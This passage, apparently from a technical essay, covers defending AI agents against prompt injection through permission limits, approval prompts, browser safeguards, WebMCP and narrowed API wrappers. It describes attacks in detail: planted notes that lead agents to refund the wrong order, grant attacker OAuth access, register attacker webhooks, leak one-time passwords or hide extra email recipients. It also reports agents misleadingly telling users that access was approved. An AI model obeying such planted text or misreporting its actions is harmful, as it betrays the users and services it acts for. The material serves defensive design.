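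In 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect private data and send it to the stranger. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. The outward communication doesn't have to look like a message. EchoLeak, for example, used an image that the employee's browser loaded automatically. A user can create the combination by accident by connecting tools from different suppliers that each looked safe alone.

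Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule later that year, its Agents Rule of Two. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval. The last property is broader than Willison's version because it also covers actions that send no data out of the system, such as deleting a file. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. An agent that reads public comments and posts to the shop's website can publish whatever a planted comment tells it to, even without access to private data.

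To enforce such a rule, the program has to record what the agent has already done. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a policy language in which an operator can declare two permissions mutually exclusive, or make one depend on another. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes judging every action against the task and its accumulated state. At the helpdesk, the program could block outgoing email once the agent had read both a ticket and a customer's record.

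That would also block nearly every useful reply. For an ordinary ticket, the agent has to read what a stranger wrote, look up the order and answer, so it needs all three properties. An assistant that manages someone's inbox needs them too. Critics can fairly object that a rule against combining them forbids much of what people want agents to do, and that having a person approve every reply uses up much of the time the agent saved.

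But an agent can have each property to a greater or lesser degree. If the helpdesk agent can read only the records of the customer who opened the ticket, it still has all three properties, but attackers who plant a note can get little from it beyond their own order history. The shop could also limit the agent to prepared replies, which leave less room for stolen data.

Limiting who an agent can send to isn't enough to prevent leaks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a permission system which ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders. A customer's inbox is such a destination, so the shop has to restrict what the agent can read before it replies, or check what the reply contains. Provenance labels like those in FIDES can be used to check the reply, but they leave the agent unable to complete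 some tasks.

An agent's permissions can't be narrowed much for some jobs. An assistant that searches a whole company's email and writes freely to clients needs broad permission both to read and to send messages. Its operator can accept the risk or have a person check what it sends.

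## When should a person confirm an action, and how?

Suppose the helpdesk employee asks the agent to refund a broken mug, but a planted note leads it to try to refund the same customer's $900 coffee machine. That refund would pass both the token check and the one-customer limit. Asking the employee before issuing the refund can establish which order they meant.

Nik Kale describes a more extreme case in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. A user asks an agent to summarize a PDF, and instructions hidden in the file lead the agent to change a customer's email address to an attacker's and trigger a password reset.

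### Which actions need a question

An employee who answers fifty tickets a day might face 150 prompts if the agent asked for confirmation before every lookup, refund and email. The shop should require confirmation only for actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

| Reason to ask | Ask the employee | Let a rule decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it | Deleting a customer's account | Adding a tag to a ticket |
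| It moves money | A refund above $100 | A smaller refund on the ticket's own order |
| The recipient is new | An email to an address the shop has never used | A reply to the ticket's verified address |
| It grants access | Changing an account's recovery address | Reading the record of the ticket's customer |

Access grants deserve particular care because they outlast the task. An outsider who gains control of an account can return without the agent's help. A step-up request for a new scope should be treated the same way. Irreversibility is harder to use as the only test. Nobody can unsend an email, but the shop can't ask about every reply, so it also has to consider how much harm the action could do. Based on interviews and other evidence from software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) makes a related suggestion that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from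 the action.

An agent can also evade a threshold by splitting a $900 refund into nine refunds of $100. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) includes this kind of splitting among twelve attacks on approval. The shop therefore has to add up each customer's refunds and compare the total with the limit.

### The transaction authorization challenge

The service often knows best whether an action needs approval, because it has the order's price and the customer's usual address. Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose a standard way for a service to demand it. At the shop, it would work like this:

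1. The agent uses its ordinary token to request a $900 refund on order 4417.
2. The orders API refuses. It returns the error code `transaction_authorization_required` and a challenge, which is a signed description of the refund.
3. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to the client, the program that deals with the authorization server.
4. The client checks the challenge's signature and expiry and sends it to the authorization server.
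5. The authorization server checks it again, decides who must approve the refund and asks that person. The client checks back every few seconds for the answer.
6. If the person approves, the authorization server issues an access token for this refund only.
7. The agent repeats its request with the new token. The API compares the request with the token and pays the refund.

The decoded challenge might contain:

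```json
{
  "iss": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://login.shop.example",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900,
  "jti": "challenge-8841",
  "txn": "refund-7f3a",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "shop_refund",
    "actions": ["refund"],
    "identifier": "order-4417",
    "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "900.00" }
  }],
  "reason": "Refunds above $100 need approval.",
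  "act": { "sub": "helpdesk-agent" }
}
```

Here the issuer is the orders API, and the audience is the authorization server. The new token must have the same `txn` value as the challenge. The authorization server may approve less than the challenge describes, such as a smaller refund, but never more. The draft's sample token lasts two minutes. The API should accept a refund token only once.

The approver can be someone other than the employee, so the shop could send large refunds to a manager. The approver sees the service's description of the action, because the draft forbids the agent to substitute its own. The prompt would show order 4417 and $900 even if the agent had described the refund as a small gesture of goodwill, but the approver would still have to notice that 4417 is the wrong order.

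The agent's software also has to support the mechanism, and a header normally indicates that support. If the software lacks that support, the service has to refuse the action or ask for confirmation another way.

The proposal is still changing. In Rosomakho's May draft (2026), approval produced a separate transaction token, which the agent sent alongside its ordinary token. The June version uses an access token instead, so services can validate it with methods they already have. It remains an individual draft and expires on 27 December 2026. The IETF lists slides about it for the OAuth working group's 23 July meeting.

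### A route the agent cannot operate

The agent's own chat window is a poor place to ask for approval. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from a red-team study in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and received it twice, both times from the outsider who had requested the reset. An agent that operates a browser may also press the approval button itself.

Kasselman and colleagues do not treat a click in the agent's interface as sufficient authorization. The authorization server has to turn the click into a grant that the service can verify, for example by sending a notification to an authenticator app on the user's phone.

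According to Kodathala and colleagues, an approval is useful only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. European regulations already impose a similar rule on banks for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes.

To test the conditions, the researchers built a gateway outside the agent's reach. It turns each tool call into a fixed description, writes the approval card from that description and has the user's phone sign a digest of it. The gateway then executes only the call it stored.

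In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the request when the card contained the agent's own description, which omitted the extra recipient, but all refused when the gateway wrote the card. Across all the attacks in this test, the models caught 30% with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

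No people took part, so these figures do not measure how often a person would notice the extra recipient. Most of the measured gain came from showing an accurate card. Confirming on a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's computer, though the phone should help more when an attacker controls that computer.

### Consent integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, studies the same problem in coding agents, which often write the text of their own approval prompts. Weng calls the missing property consent integrity and gives it four conditions:

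- Trusted software describes the action by examining the action itself.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, even if the agent has disguised the command.
- The description and the person's answer travel through a channel that the agent cannot write to or answer.
- The approval works for that action and no other.

Weng's design places a mediator between the agent and the computer. The mediator decodes disguised commands and reads any script that a command would run. It asks the user to approve commands that look dangerous and those it cannot interpret, which it marks "uninspectable". It lets the rest run without a prompt. Before executing an approved command, it compares the command's digest with the one the user approved.

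The prototype implements the analysis, the description and the final comparison in about 500 lines of Python. Weng assumed the other two parts, which are a secure channel to the user and a sandbox that forces every action through the mediator. The tests used collections of commands rather than a live agent.

| Collection | Commands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs | 1,330 | Flagged 90.0%, let 10.0% through without a prompt |
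| Examples of normal use | 28,798 | Marked 87.0% uninspectable, let 4.1% through without a prompt |

Every abuse that got through used a program on the mediator's trust list. Most of the normal commands the mediator could not inspect used programs missing from that list. A longer list therefore reduces prompts but lets more abuses through, and Weng found no way for this kind of mediator to avoid the trade-off.

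A service with a narrow API can more easily show a person what they are confirming. A shell command can do almost anything, while a refund request has an order number and an amount, which the service can display without decoding.

Even an exact description can go out of date. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes "stale consent", in which the approved call stays the same but its effect changes before it runs. For example, an employee might approve an email to a mailing list, and somebody might add an outsider before the email goes out. The paper's remedy starts with a dry run, so that the person approves the effect.

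### Draft first, commit later

A service can guard against such changes by splitting a write into two operations. At the shop, `draft_refund` would store the order, the amount and the ticket number without moving money. `commit_refund` would accept only the draft's ID, so the agent could not change the details at that point.

Teaching slides from UT Austin give a sample draft for publishing a make-up quiz. The draft lists the student, the opening and closing times, a digest of the questions, and preconditions, including that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. The approval must match a digest of the whole draft, so changing any value invalidates the approval. A refund draft could require that the shop has not already refunded the order, which would prevent a duplicate payment.

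The split does little if the model can call both operations freely, because planted instructions can lead it to call both. The commit has to depend on something the model cannot produce, such as a person's approval or a record of what the user asked for.

SC Media's commentary proposes a signed record for this purpose. When the user makes a request, the agent's program hashes the request together with the operation it calls for and signs the hash. Each tool then checks the signature and refuses any operation that differs from the one in the record. This would stop the email change in the PDF example, because the user asked only for a summary.

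Recording only a hash of the employee's words would not stop the wrong refund, because the employee did ask for a refund and the hash does not show which order they meant. The record has to include the order number and price. The employee could select the broken mug's order on the ticket screen, and the program could save both values before the agent reads the ticket. The commit step would then compare the draft with the saved values and find that order 4417 does not match. If the employee had only typed "deal with this ticket", the program would have no order number to compare, and the service would have to ask the employee for it.

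*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger for steps that are harmful only in combination, which shows the approver what combination the pending action would complete. At the helpdesk, the approval prompt for an outgoing reply could include a warning that the reply contains another customer's order history.

### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful users would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless, and Anthropic says that most are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

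The company's test with planted commands is better evidence. According to Hyrax, testers saw a dangerous command presented as a permission request, and 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were paid, so they may have cared less than people protecting their own files, but that alone would not explain the decline during a session.

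Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make the consequences clear, as when a request to run `python3 setup.py` does not show what is in the script. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often prompts prevent harm.

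*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Code review differs from answering a confirmation prompt, and the agents' code may have improved in the meantime.

Habit also makes past approvals a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or behind schedule. Software that learns permissions from those clicks could grant access the user never thought about.

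### Sandboxes and automatic review

A sandbox reduces confirmation prompts by letting the agent act freely where it can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox suits file edits and test runs better than refunds, since a refund takes effect at the service, outside the sandbox.

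In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but Enterprise and API customers still have to turn it on. Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the test with planted commands, and that this rate did not fall as the session went on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the classifier may still allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear, and recommends isolated environments.

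Other tests gave less favourable results. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that on Anthropic's earlier benchmarks, the classifier missed 17% of real cases of agents overreaching and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test that used 128 ambiguous scenarios about running servers and deploying software. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, many of which were file edits that never went to the classifier. That test came before the August release, so the current version may do better.

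The results are less contradictory than they look. A classifier can recognize a command that would be dangerous for almost any user, but in an ambiguous case the right answer depends on what the particular user wanted, which the classifier may have no way to determine.

### More prompts or fewer

Supporters of more prompts can point to these cases. The employee knows which order they meant, and a signed approval gives the shop a record of who agreed to what. Even a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous action is better than none if asking has no downside.

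But each routine prompt seems to make people less likely to catch a dangerous one. An attacker can exploit this by making the agent send many approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues found that this attack succeeded 45% to 60% of the time even against their own gateway, though a simulated person answered the requests.

People may pay more attention if they are asked fewer, larger questions, such as whether to approve a plan. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the work, so the figure doesn't show that people would spot an attack in a plan. The agent may also depart from an approved plan after it reads hostile text, unless software holds it to the plan.

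Prompts that offer limited permissions can also reduce the number of later prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* tested prompts with options such as access to a single folder, and participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. At the helpdesk, an employee might approve all refunds up to $40 for one customer that day.

I think the case for fewer prompts is stronger. The shop should let rules handle routine actions and ask the employee only about those in the middle column of the earlier table. It also shouldn't rely on the employee's answers to contain an attack, because about six in seven of Anthropic's testers let the dangerous command through. Its daily limit on refunds should be an amount it can afford to lose if the employee approves every request.

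## What can a service do when the agent uses a person's logged-in browser?

An approval on the employee's phone is useful because the agent cannot give it. An agent working in the employee's browser can press almost any button the employee can, including the ones that approve requests. Many websites have no API for the tasks an agent would do there, so the browser is often the only way to connect an agent to them.

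### Why the browser is the hardest interface

Every request from the agent carries the employee's session cookie, and the service's checks for forged requests pass because the agent submits the genuine form. The agent also bypasses the usual defence against clickjacking, in which a hostile site embeds a real page in its own, disguises it, and tricks a person into clicking a button on it. Services block other sites from embedding their pages, but the agent opens the page directly.

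Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one origin (the scheme, host name and port in a page's address) from reading a page on another. An agent can bypass this separation by reading a page on one site and typing what it read into another. Hossen cites a demonstration against Perplexity's Comet browser in which a user asked the agent to summarize a public page. A comment on the page led the agent to read a one-time password in the user's mailbox and post it back.

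A policy check also gets less information from a browser action than from an API call. A call such as `send_email(recipient, subject, body)` shows what it will do, while a browser agent's action may be just `click(101)`. Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, point out that the same click could publish a comment, send a private message or reset a password, depending on the page. A model that reads the page to find out what the click will do will also read any instructions that strangers have planted there.

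Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, distinguishes bugs in a browser agent, which its vendor can patch, from the authority the agent has while it works, which patches don't change.

### An approval the user never asked for

In consent phishing, an attacker registers a program with a service and persuades a signed-in person to approve the program's access to their account on the service's genuine consent page. *The Agent Clicks Approve* tests whether text planted on another page can get the person's agent to click the approve button. Hossen built a small web server that gave each party its own origin, so the browser treated the page with the planted text and the consent page as different sites.

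In the first scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page says the export is blocked until someone clears an access review, and tells the reader to use the default positive option. The note links to the review, where a program called Billing Export Helper requests access to an account called Billing Workspace. The only button is "Approve access".

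The second scenario involves a webhook, a URL that a service sends a message to whenever something happens in an account. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide. A note in the guide says one webhook is still missing and gives a URL on an outside host. If the agent registers it, the account's billing events go to the attacker from then on.

In both notes, the attacker's goal appears as a step in the user's own task, with no instruction to disregard the user. Both leave the attacker with access after the agent has stopped.

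Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 with an open-source browser agent, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Without a defence, the agent completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs (53 access grants and 20 webhooks). It never did so in the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the planted one. In the access scenario, the harmless page didn't link to the access review, so the agent had little opportunity to grant access. The webhook scenario is a better comparison because the harmless guide kept its link to the settings page, and the agent registered no webhooks in the 20 runs with that guide.

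The consent page gave some warning. In all 53 approvals, it showed an access code containing the word "privileged", and in ten it also showed a notice to review the request first.

Hossen then added a policy to the agent's prompt stating that only the user's task could authorize an approval, and that text on a page could not add to that authority. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the access in 7 of 10 attacks. It also failed to complete 1 of 10 grants the user had requested.

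The same policy did much better on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. That version marked the planted note as untrusted in the page's code, named the parties' roles in the web addresses and used the words "OAuth consent". If the pages made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The versions differed in several ways, so the test does not show which cue helped. Real attackers will not label their own notes as untrusted, so a developer who tests a prompt on labelled pages may overestimate how well it works.

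The 73 out of 73 result applies to two models and to direct, clearly visible notes. On the labelled pages without a defence, GPT-5.4 approved the access in only 4 of 10 attacks. A vaguer note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 on GPT-5.4. Newer models may also resist better, as Anthropic's results for Opus 5 in the browser suggest, but a service cannot count on that because its users choose the model.

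### The authority envelope gate

Hossen's remedy moves the decision to the service, where the user's authority and the page's choice of program or address arrive in the same request. The authority envelope is the exact set of access-granting actions, with their parameters, that the user's task authorizes. The gate works like this:

1. Before the agent starts, software derives the envelope from the user's task alone and gives it to the service.
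2. The agent reads pages and submits forms as usual. Its prompt contains nothing about the gate.
3. When a request to grant access arrives, the service identifies its parameters. For an approval, it takes the program and account from its own record of the pending request. For a webhook, it takes the address from the form.
4. The service completes the request only if those parameters are in the envelope. Otherwise it returns an error page.

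If *E*(*t*) is the envelope for task *t*, the service accepts a request *r* only when

*r* ∈ *E*(*t*)

Text on a page can change *r*, but it cannot change *E*(*t*), because the service stored the envelope before the agent opened any page.

| The user's task | The envelope |
|---|---|
| Summarize the billing export page | Empty |
| Approve Billing Export Helper's access to Billing Workspace, then summarize | That program and that account, with the access listed in the pending request |
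| Register the event receiver at a stated address | That address |
| Complete any pending setup tasks in the guide | Empty |

The near-miss test checked whether the gate compares every field or only the general kind of action. The task authorized Billing Export Helper to access an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. The gate rejected all 13 requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent in its five runs. GPT-5.5 sent none in eight runs and told the user that the accounts did not match. An envelope that named only the program would have let Claude's requests through.

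| Test | Completed without the gate | Completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted note, action not in the task | 73 of 73 | 0 of 70 |
| Harmless page, same task | 0 of 19 | 0 of 73 |
| Action named in the task | 19 of 19 | 73 of 73 |
| Task and page name different accounts | Not tested | 0 of 13 |

The agent was just as easy to mislead with the gate in place. It sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs and often retried after an error, so the service rejected 103 requests in total.

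The planted note also affected what the agent told its user. In 49 of the 53 gated runs with an access request, the agent recommended approving the review in its final answer. In two others, it claimed that the access had been approved. A user who followed the recommendation would press the button themselves and give the attacker access. The service therefore needs to tell the user directly that it refused a request, and why.

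### What a real service would need

An attack task has an empty envelope, so a correctly programmed gate must reject every request in those runs. The more informative results are that the agents kept sending the requests and that the gate blocked no grant the user had asked for. Both results depend on the service having the right envelope, which the test supplied.

In some runs, a short program derived the envelope by matching the task against two fixed sentence patterns, and any other wording produced an empty envelope. In the remaining runs, the envelope was written out beside the task, as an application might do using a form the user had filled in. Real users phrase requests in many ways. A model could derive envelopes from those requests, but it could misread a vague one, as can the models that write policies for tool calls. A mistake would either block something the user wanted or allow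 something they did not want.

A vague task can cause legitimate actions to be blocked even when it is read perfectly. "Complete any pending setup tasks" gives no address for billing events, so the gate refuses every address, including a legitimate one. The user then has to repeat the task with the address in it. The only addresses listed in the test's guides were the attacker's, so the results do not show how often users would have to do this.

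The service also needs a signal that an agent is using the session, and it must receive the envelope through a channel that web pages cannot write to. Signed requests could identify the agent. If the agent's software doesn't identify itself, the session looks normal and the service has no envelope to apply, so the gate protects only people whose agent software supports it. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both the agent software and the service, so the gate could be introduced there first. For webhooks, the agent's browser or a proxy could make the comparison instead of the service, because the request contains the whole address. Checking an approval, however, requires the service's record of what the program asked for.

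A working installation would still have two gaps. Hossen's gate accepts whatever scope the pending request contains, and the requesting program chooses that scope, so a real envelope would also have to name the scope. An attacker could also direct the agent to an ungated page with a similar effect, such as one that adds a collaborator to the account.

The test server had no login and never asked for further proof of identity. Some real services also accept an approval from an active session without further proof. Others require a password, a second factor or an administrator's consent for sensitive access, and the test did not measure how often an agent would get past these checks. A service that receives no envelopes can add such a check now, without anyone else's cooperation, preferably on a device the agent cannot operate.

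### Rules published by the website

A website can also publish rules for agents to follow. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called `agent-permissions.json`, modelled on `robots.txt`, the file in which websites tell search engines what they may crawl. The billing service's file might include:

```json
"resource_rules": [
  {
    "verb": "click_element",
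    "selector": "#approve-access",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
  },
  {
    "verb": "submit_form",
    "selector": "#add-webhook",
    "allowed": false
  }
]
```

The selector identifies an element on the page. The first rule lets an agent press the approval button only after a person confirms, and the second forbids it from submitting the webhook form. Other rules can limit how often an agent acts, for example to ten posts an hour. The file can also point to an API that agents should use instead and include guidelines in plain English, such as a ban on sending private messages to users.

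The proposal deliberately includes no enforcement. Search engines have mostly obeyed `robots.txt`, while companies that scrape data have often ignored it. But the agent's developer, not the model, chooses whether to comply. Marro and colleagues' software checks each click against the proposed file before the browser carries it out. If a developer builds in that check, it will block a click on a forbidden button even when a planted note has misled the model into attempting it.

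The plain-English guidelines have no such check. They go into the model's prompt, so a hostile site could use them for prompt injection, and Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat them as untrusted. The fixed rules are the same for every visitor, so they cannot allow the webhook a user asked for while forbidding an attacker's. Marro and colleagues built a library for agents and a tool that generates the files, but report no tests against attacks.

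### Confining the text within a page

Chrome and other browsers separate content by site, but a single shop page can contain the shop's buttons, customers' reviews and an advertisement. *Prismata* separates the parts of a page by author, labelling each one as developer, user, hosted party (such as a marketplace seller) or external (such as an advertiser). It runs between the agent and the browser and needs no changes to the website.

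A browser represents a page as a tree of nested elements. To reach a button, Prismata follows the path from the root of the tree through the sections that contain it. It then does four things:

1. For each button, link or field, a model sees only the user's task and that element's path, and decides whether the task needs the element. A planted review elsewhere on the page cannot affect the decision.
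2. A model labels the path from the top down, one level at a time. If it meets a heading such as "Reviews", everything below gets the user label before any model reads it. An element can never have a more trusted label than the section around it.
3. Another model, which sees the task and none of the page, decides which authors' content the agent needs.
4. Ordinary code removes the rest, disables elements the task does not need, and refuses any click on them.

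Each element gets the lower of the two permissions from the first two steps:

permission(*e*) = min( scope check(*e*), author check(*e*) )

An attacker therefore has to defeat both checks, which requires hostile text on the path to the button with no heading or similar cue above it. Villa and Tan looked for such paths in 5,664 web pages. Of 90,408 paths to untrusted content, 1,086 led to something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no warning cue. Of those 94, 79 were ordinary links and 15 were buttons or other controls. Language models did the labelling, so these counts are estimates, but the dangerous arrangement seems to be rare.

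In tests with three kinds of planted pop-up on a benchmark of simulated websites, Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata, compared with 29.9% without it. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini and was not very capable to begin with, so the loss may not be as small for a stronger agent doing more complicated work. On a matched set of 20 tasks, Prismata raised the cost of model calls from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused many of its labels.

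In separate tests on 20 tasks, attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 65% to 100% of the time without Prismata and never with it. But an attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content, even if it didn't grant a stranger access. A second benchmark includes attacks on account settings, such as changing the user's email address, but at most one of its 21 attacks succeeded even without Prismata, so it adds little evidence about how well Prismata prevents them.

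Prismata processes only text, so instructions hidden in an image could still reach an agent that looks at screenshots. It also does not address hostile text that the agent must read to do its task, such as a fake review when the user wants the best-reviewed product. A service can make this kind of defence more reliable by marking everything its users write with clear headings and accurate labels. Accessibility guidelines already call for much of this.

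### Safeguards in Chrome

Google has built some of these ideas into its browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes several layers around the Gemini model that operates it:

- A second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each proposed action. It sees the user's goal and a description of the action, but no unfiltered web content.
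- Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version tracked only the second list.
- The agent asks the user before it opens certain banking or medical sites, signs in with a stored password, makes a purchase or sends a message.
- A classifier checks every page for planted instructions.

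*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the critic, the limits on sites and the pauses for approval as part of auto browse, Chrome's feature for automating tasks. Chrome also marks the user's browsing history to show which pages the agent opened in the background. This helps the employee and their company reconstruct what happened, but the shop's server has no access to the history.

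The critic would probably reject the access grant in Hossen's first scenario, because approving a program does not serve a request for a summary. The webhook would be harder to catch, because registering an address fits the user's request for setup and the task contains no address for the critic to compare it with. A confirmation prompt might help if it showed the address and the user knew which one to expect.

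Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate, so it is unclear to anyone outside Google how well these layers work. A website also cannot rely on them, because its next visitor may use an agent that has none of them.

### WebMCP

Instead of leaving agents to interpret its buttons, a website can declare what they may do. WebMCP, which Google (2026) describes as a proposed web standard, lets a page offer tools to an agent in the browser. Developers can define a tool in JavaScript or add annotations to an existing form. The helpdesk page might declare one like this:

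```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "refund_order",
  description: "Refund one order on the open ticket.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      order_id: { type: "number" },
      amount: { type: "number" }
    },
    required: ["order_id", "amount"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async ({ order_id, amount }) =>
    requestRefund(order_id, amount)
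});
```

This replaces `click(101)` with a named action and its arguments, which a policy check can compare with the user's task. It does not solve the identity problem. An ordinary MCP server can require a token issued for the agent, but a WebMCP tool runs inside the page, in the user's signed-in session. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) assumes that agents can inherit the user's identity from the browser and use information from several websites.

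*Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) describes three safety hints that a tool's author can add: one for tools that only read, one for tools whose results contain untrusted text, and one for tools with serious or irreversible effects. The second hint gives an agent the provenance information that FIDES needs, and it comes directly from the tool's author, who knows which fields customers can write. But the hints do not enforce anything. Google (2026) tells sites to mark serious actions so that the agent or browser can ask the user first, but the agent's developer decides whether the agent asks.

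A hostile site can also provide false hints or put instructions in a tool's name or description. Google (2026) warns agent developers about this and about text planted in the results of legitimate tools. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that appear or change while the agent is working. Attacks that hijacked a tool stole data in up to 100% of cases but often disrupted the user's task. Attacks that only changed how the model understood a tool were harder to notice, because the agent still completed up to 85% of its tasks. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) finds flaws in how the draft specification handles trust, and proposes stricter browser checks combined with several models that inspect each tool's text.

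The shop has no reason to attack its own employees, but its page may load code from other companies. By default, Chrome does not let a frame from another site register tools. That rule does not cover an outside script that the shop includes directly in its page, because the browser treats it as the shop's own.

WebMCP is also still experimental. Chrome released an early preview in February 2026. According to notes by a W3C Community Group, the specification is a draft outside the standards track of the W3C, the main standards body for the web. In August, the vendor blog MCP Playground (2026) reported that Chrome's public trial covers versions 149 to 156, Edge users must turn on a setting to use the feature, and Firefox and Safari have not committed to it.

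Even where the browser supports WebMCP, an agent can ignore the declared tool and press the ordinary "Refund" button. A $100 limit written into the tool's JavaScript would not apply to that click. The shop has to enforce the limit on its server, which receives refund requests from both the tool and the button.

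## How should an existing API be wrapped for an agent?

Companies usually add a wrapper to an internal API rather than rewrite it for an agent. The wrapper is a layer between the agent and the API that exposes fewer and safer operations. At the helpdesk, it is the MCP server that passes the agent's calls to the shop's internal API. The wrapper's design largely determines what an attacker can achieve by planting a note.

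### A wrapper that exposes everything

Suppose a developer generates the MCP server from the internal API's documentation, so that every operation becomes a tool. The developer then adds one tool for reading couriers' web pages and another for database queries. The agent can now call:

```
get_customer(search)                  # returns the full record
refund_order(order_id, amount)
send_email(to, subject, body)
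update_customer(customer_id, fields)
delete_customer(customer_id)
fetch_url(url)
run_query(sql)
```

The server sends every call with the old back-office key, which works for every customer. This wrapper takes an afternoon to build and handles ordinary tickets well. But the model fills in every argument, so a stranger's ticket can influence any of them.

Sharing one authorization among callers is risky even if nobody plants an instruction. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP servers that obtain authorization once, store it, and use it for whoever calls next. It reports that 46.4% of the 6,137 servers analysed either had no authorization check or reused an earlier authorization without checking the caller. An attacker needs a way to reach a server that a legitimate user has already authorized. Many MCP servers run only on one person's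 computer, so the share that outsiders could exploit is probably lower.

The tools in the redesigned wrapper do less, and the model has fewer arguments to fill in.

| Before | After | What the model no longer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| `get_customer(search)` | `get_ticket_customer()` and `list_orders()` | Whose record to read |
| `refund_order(order_id, amount)` | `draft_refund(item_id, reason)` and `commit_refund(draft_id)` | The amount |
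| `send_email(to, subject, body)` | `reply_to_ticket(text)` | The recipient |
| `update_customer(customer_id, fields)` | `tag_ticket(tag)` | Which record and fields to change |
| `fetch_url(url)` | `get_delivery_status(order_id)` | The address to contact |
| `delete_customer(customer_id)` | No tool | Whether to delete an account |
| `run_query(sql)` | No tool | Which data to search |

Employees can still delete accounts and run queries themselves. The new wrapper also blocks operations by default, so if the shop adds one to its internal API, the agent can't call it until somebody writes a tool for it. The generated wrapper would have exposed it automatically.

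### Where the customer's identity comes from

The new tools don't take the customer as an argument. *Rogue Agents*, a blog post from Twilio, which sells messaging APIs, recommends treating a language model as an untrusted client, like a browser. An online shop's server looks up an item's price instead of accepting one from the browser. In Twilio's assistant product, software outside the model adds headers identifying the user and session to each request. A developer can use that identity to look up the user's phone number and text them, so the model never supplies a number. Twilio gives no test results, but the reasoning holds without them, because an injection can change only what the model writes.

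The helpdesk server needs to know both the employee and the ticket. The employee comes from the verified token. The agent's program works through the tickets one at a time and sends the current ticket's number in a header. The server then finds the customer from the ticket:

```python
def draft_refund(ctx, item_id: int, reason: Reason):
    # ctx holds the verified token and the ticket number.
    # The model supplies only item_id and reason.
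    ticket = tickets.get(ctx.ticket_id)
    require(ticket.assignee == ctx.token.sub)

    item = items.get(item_id)
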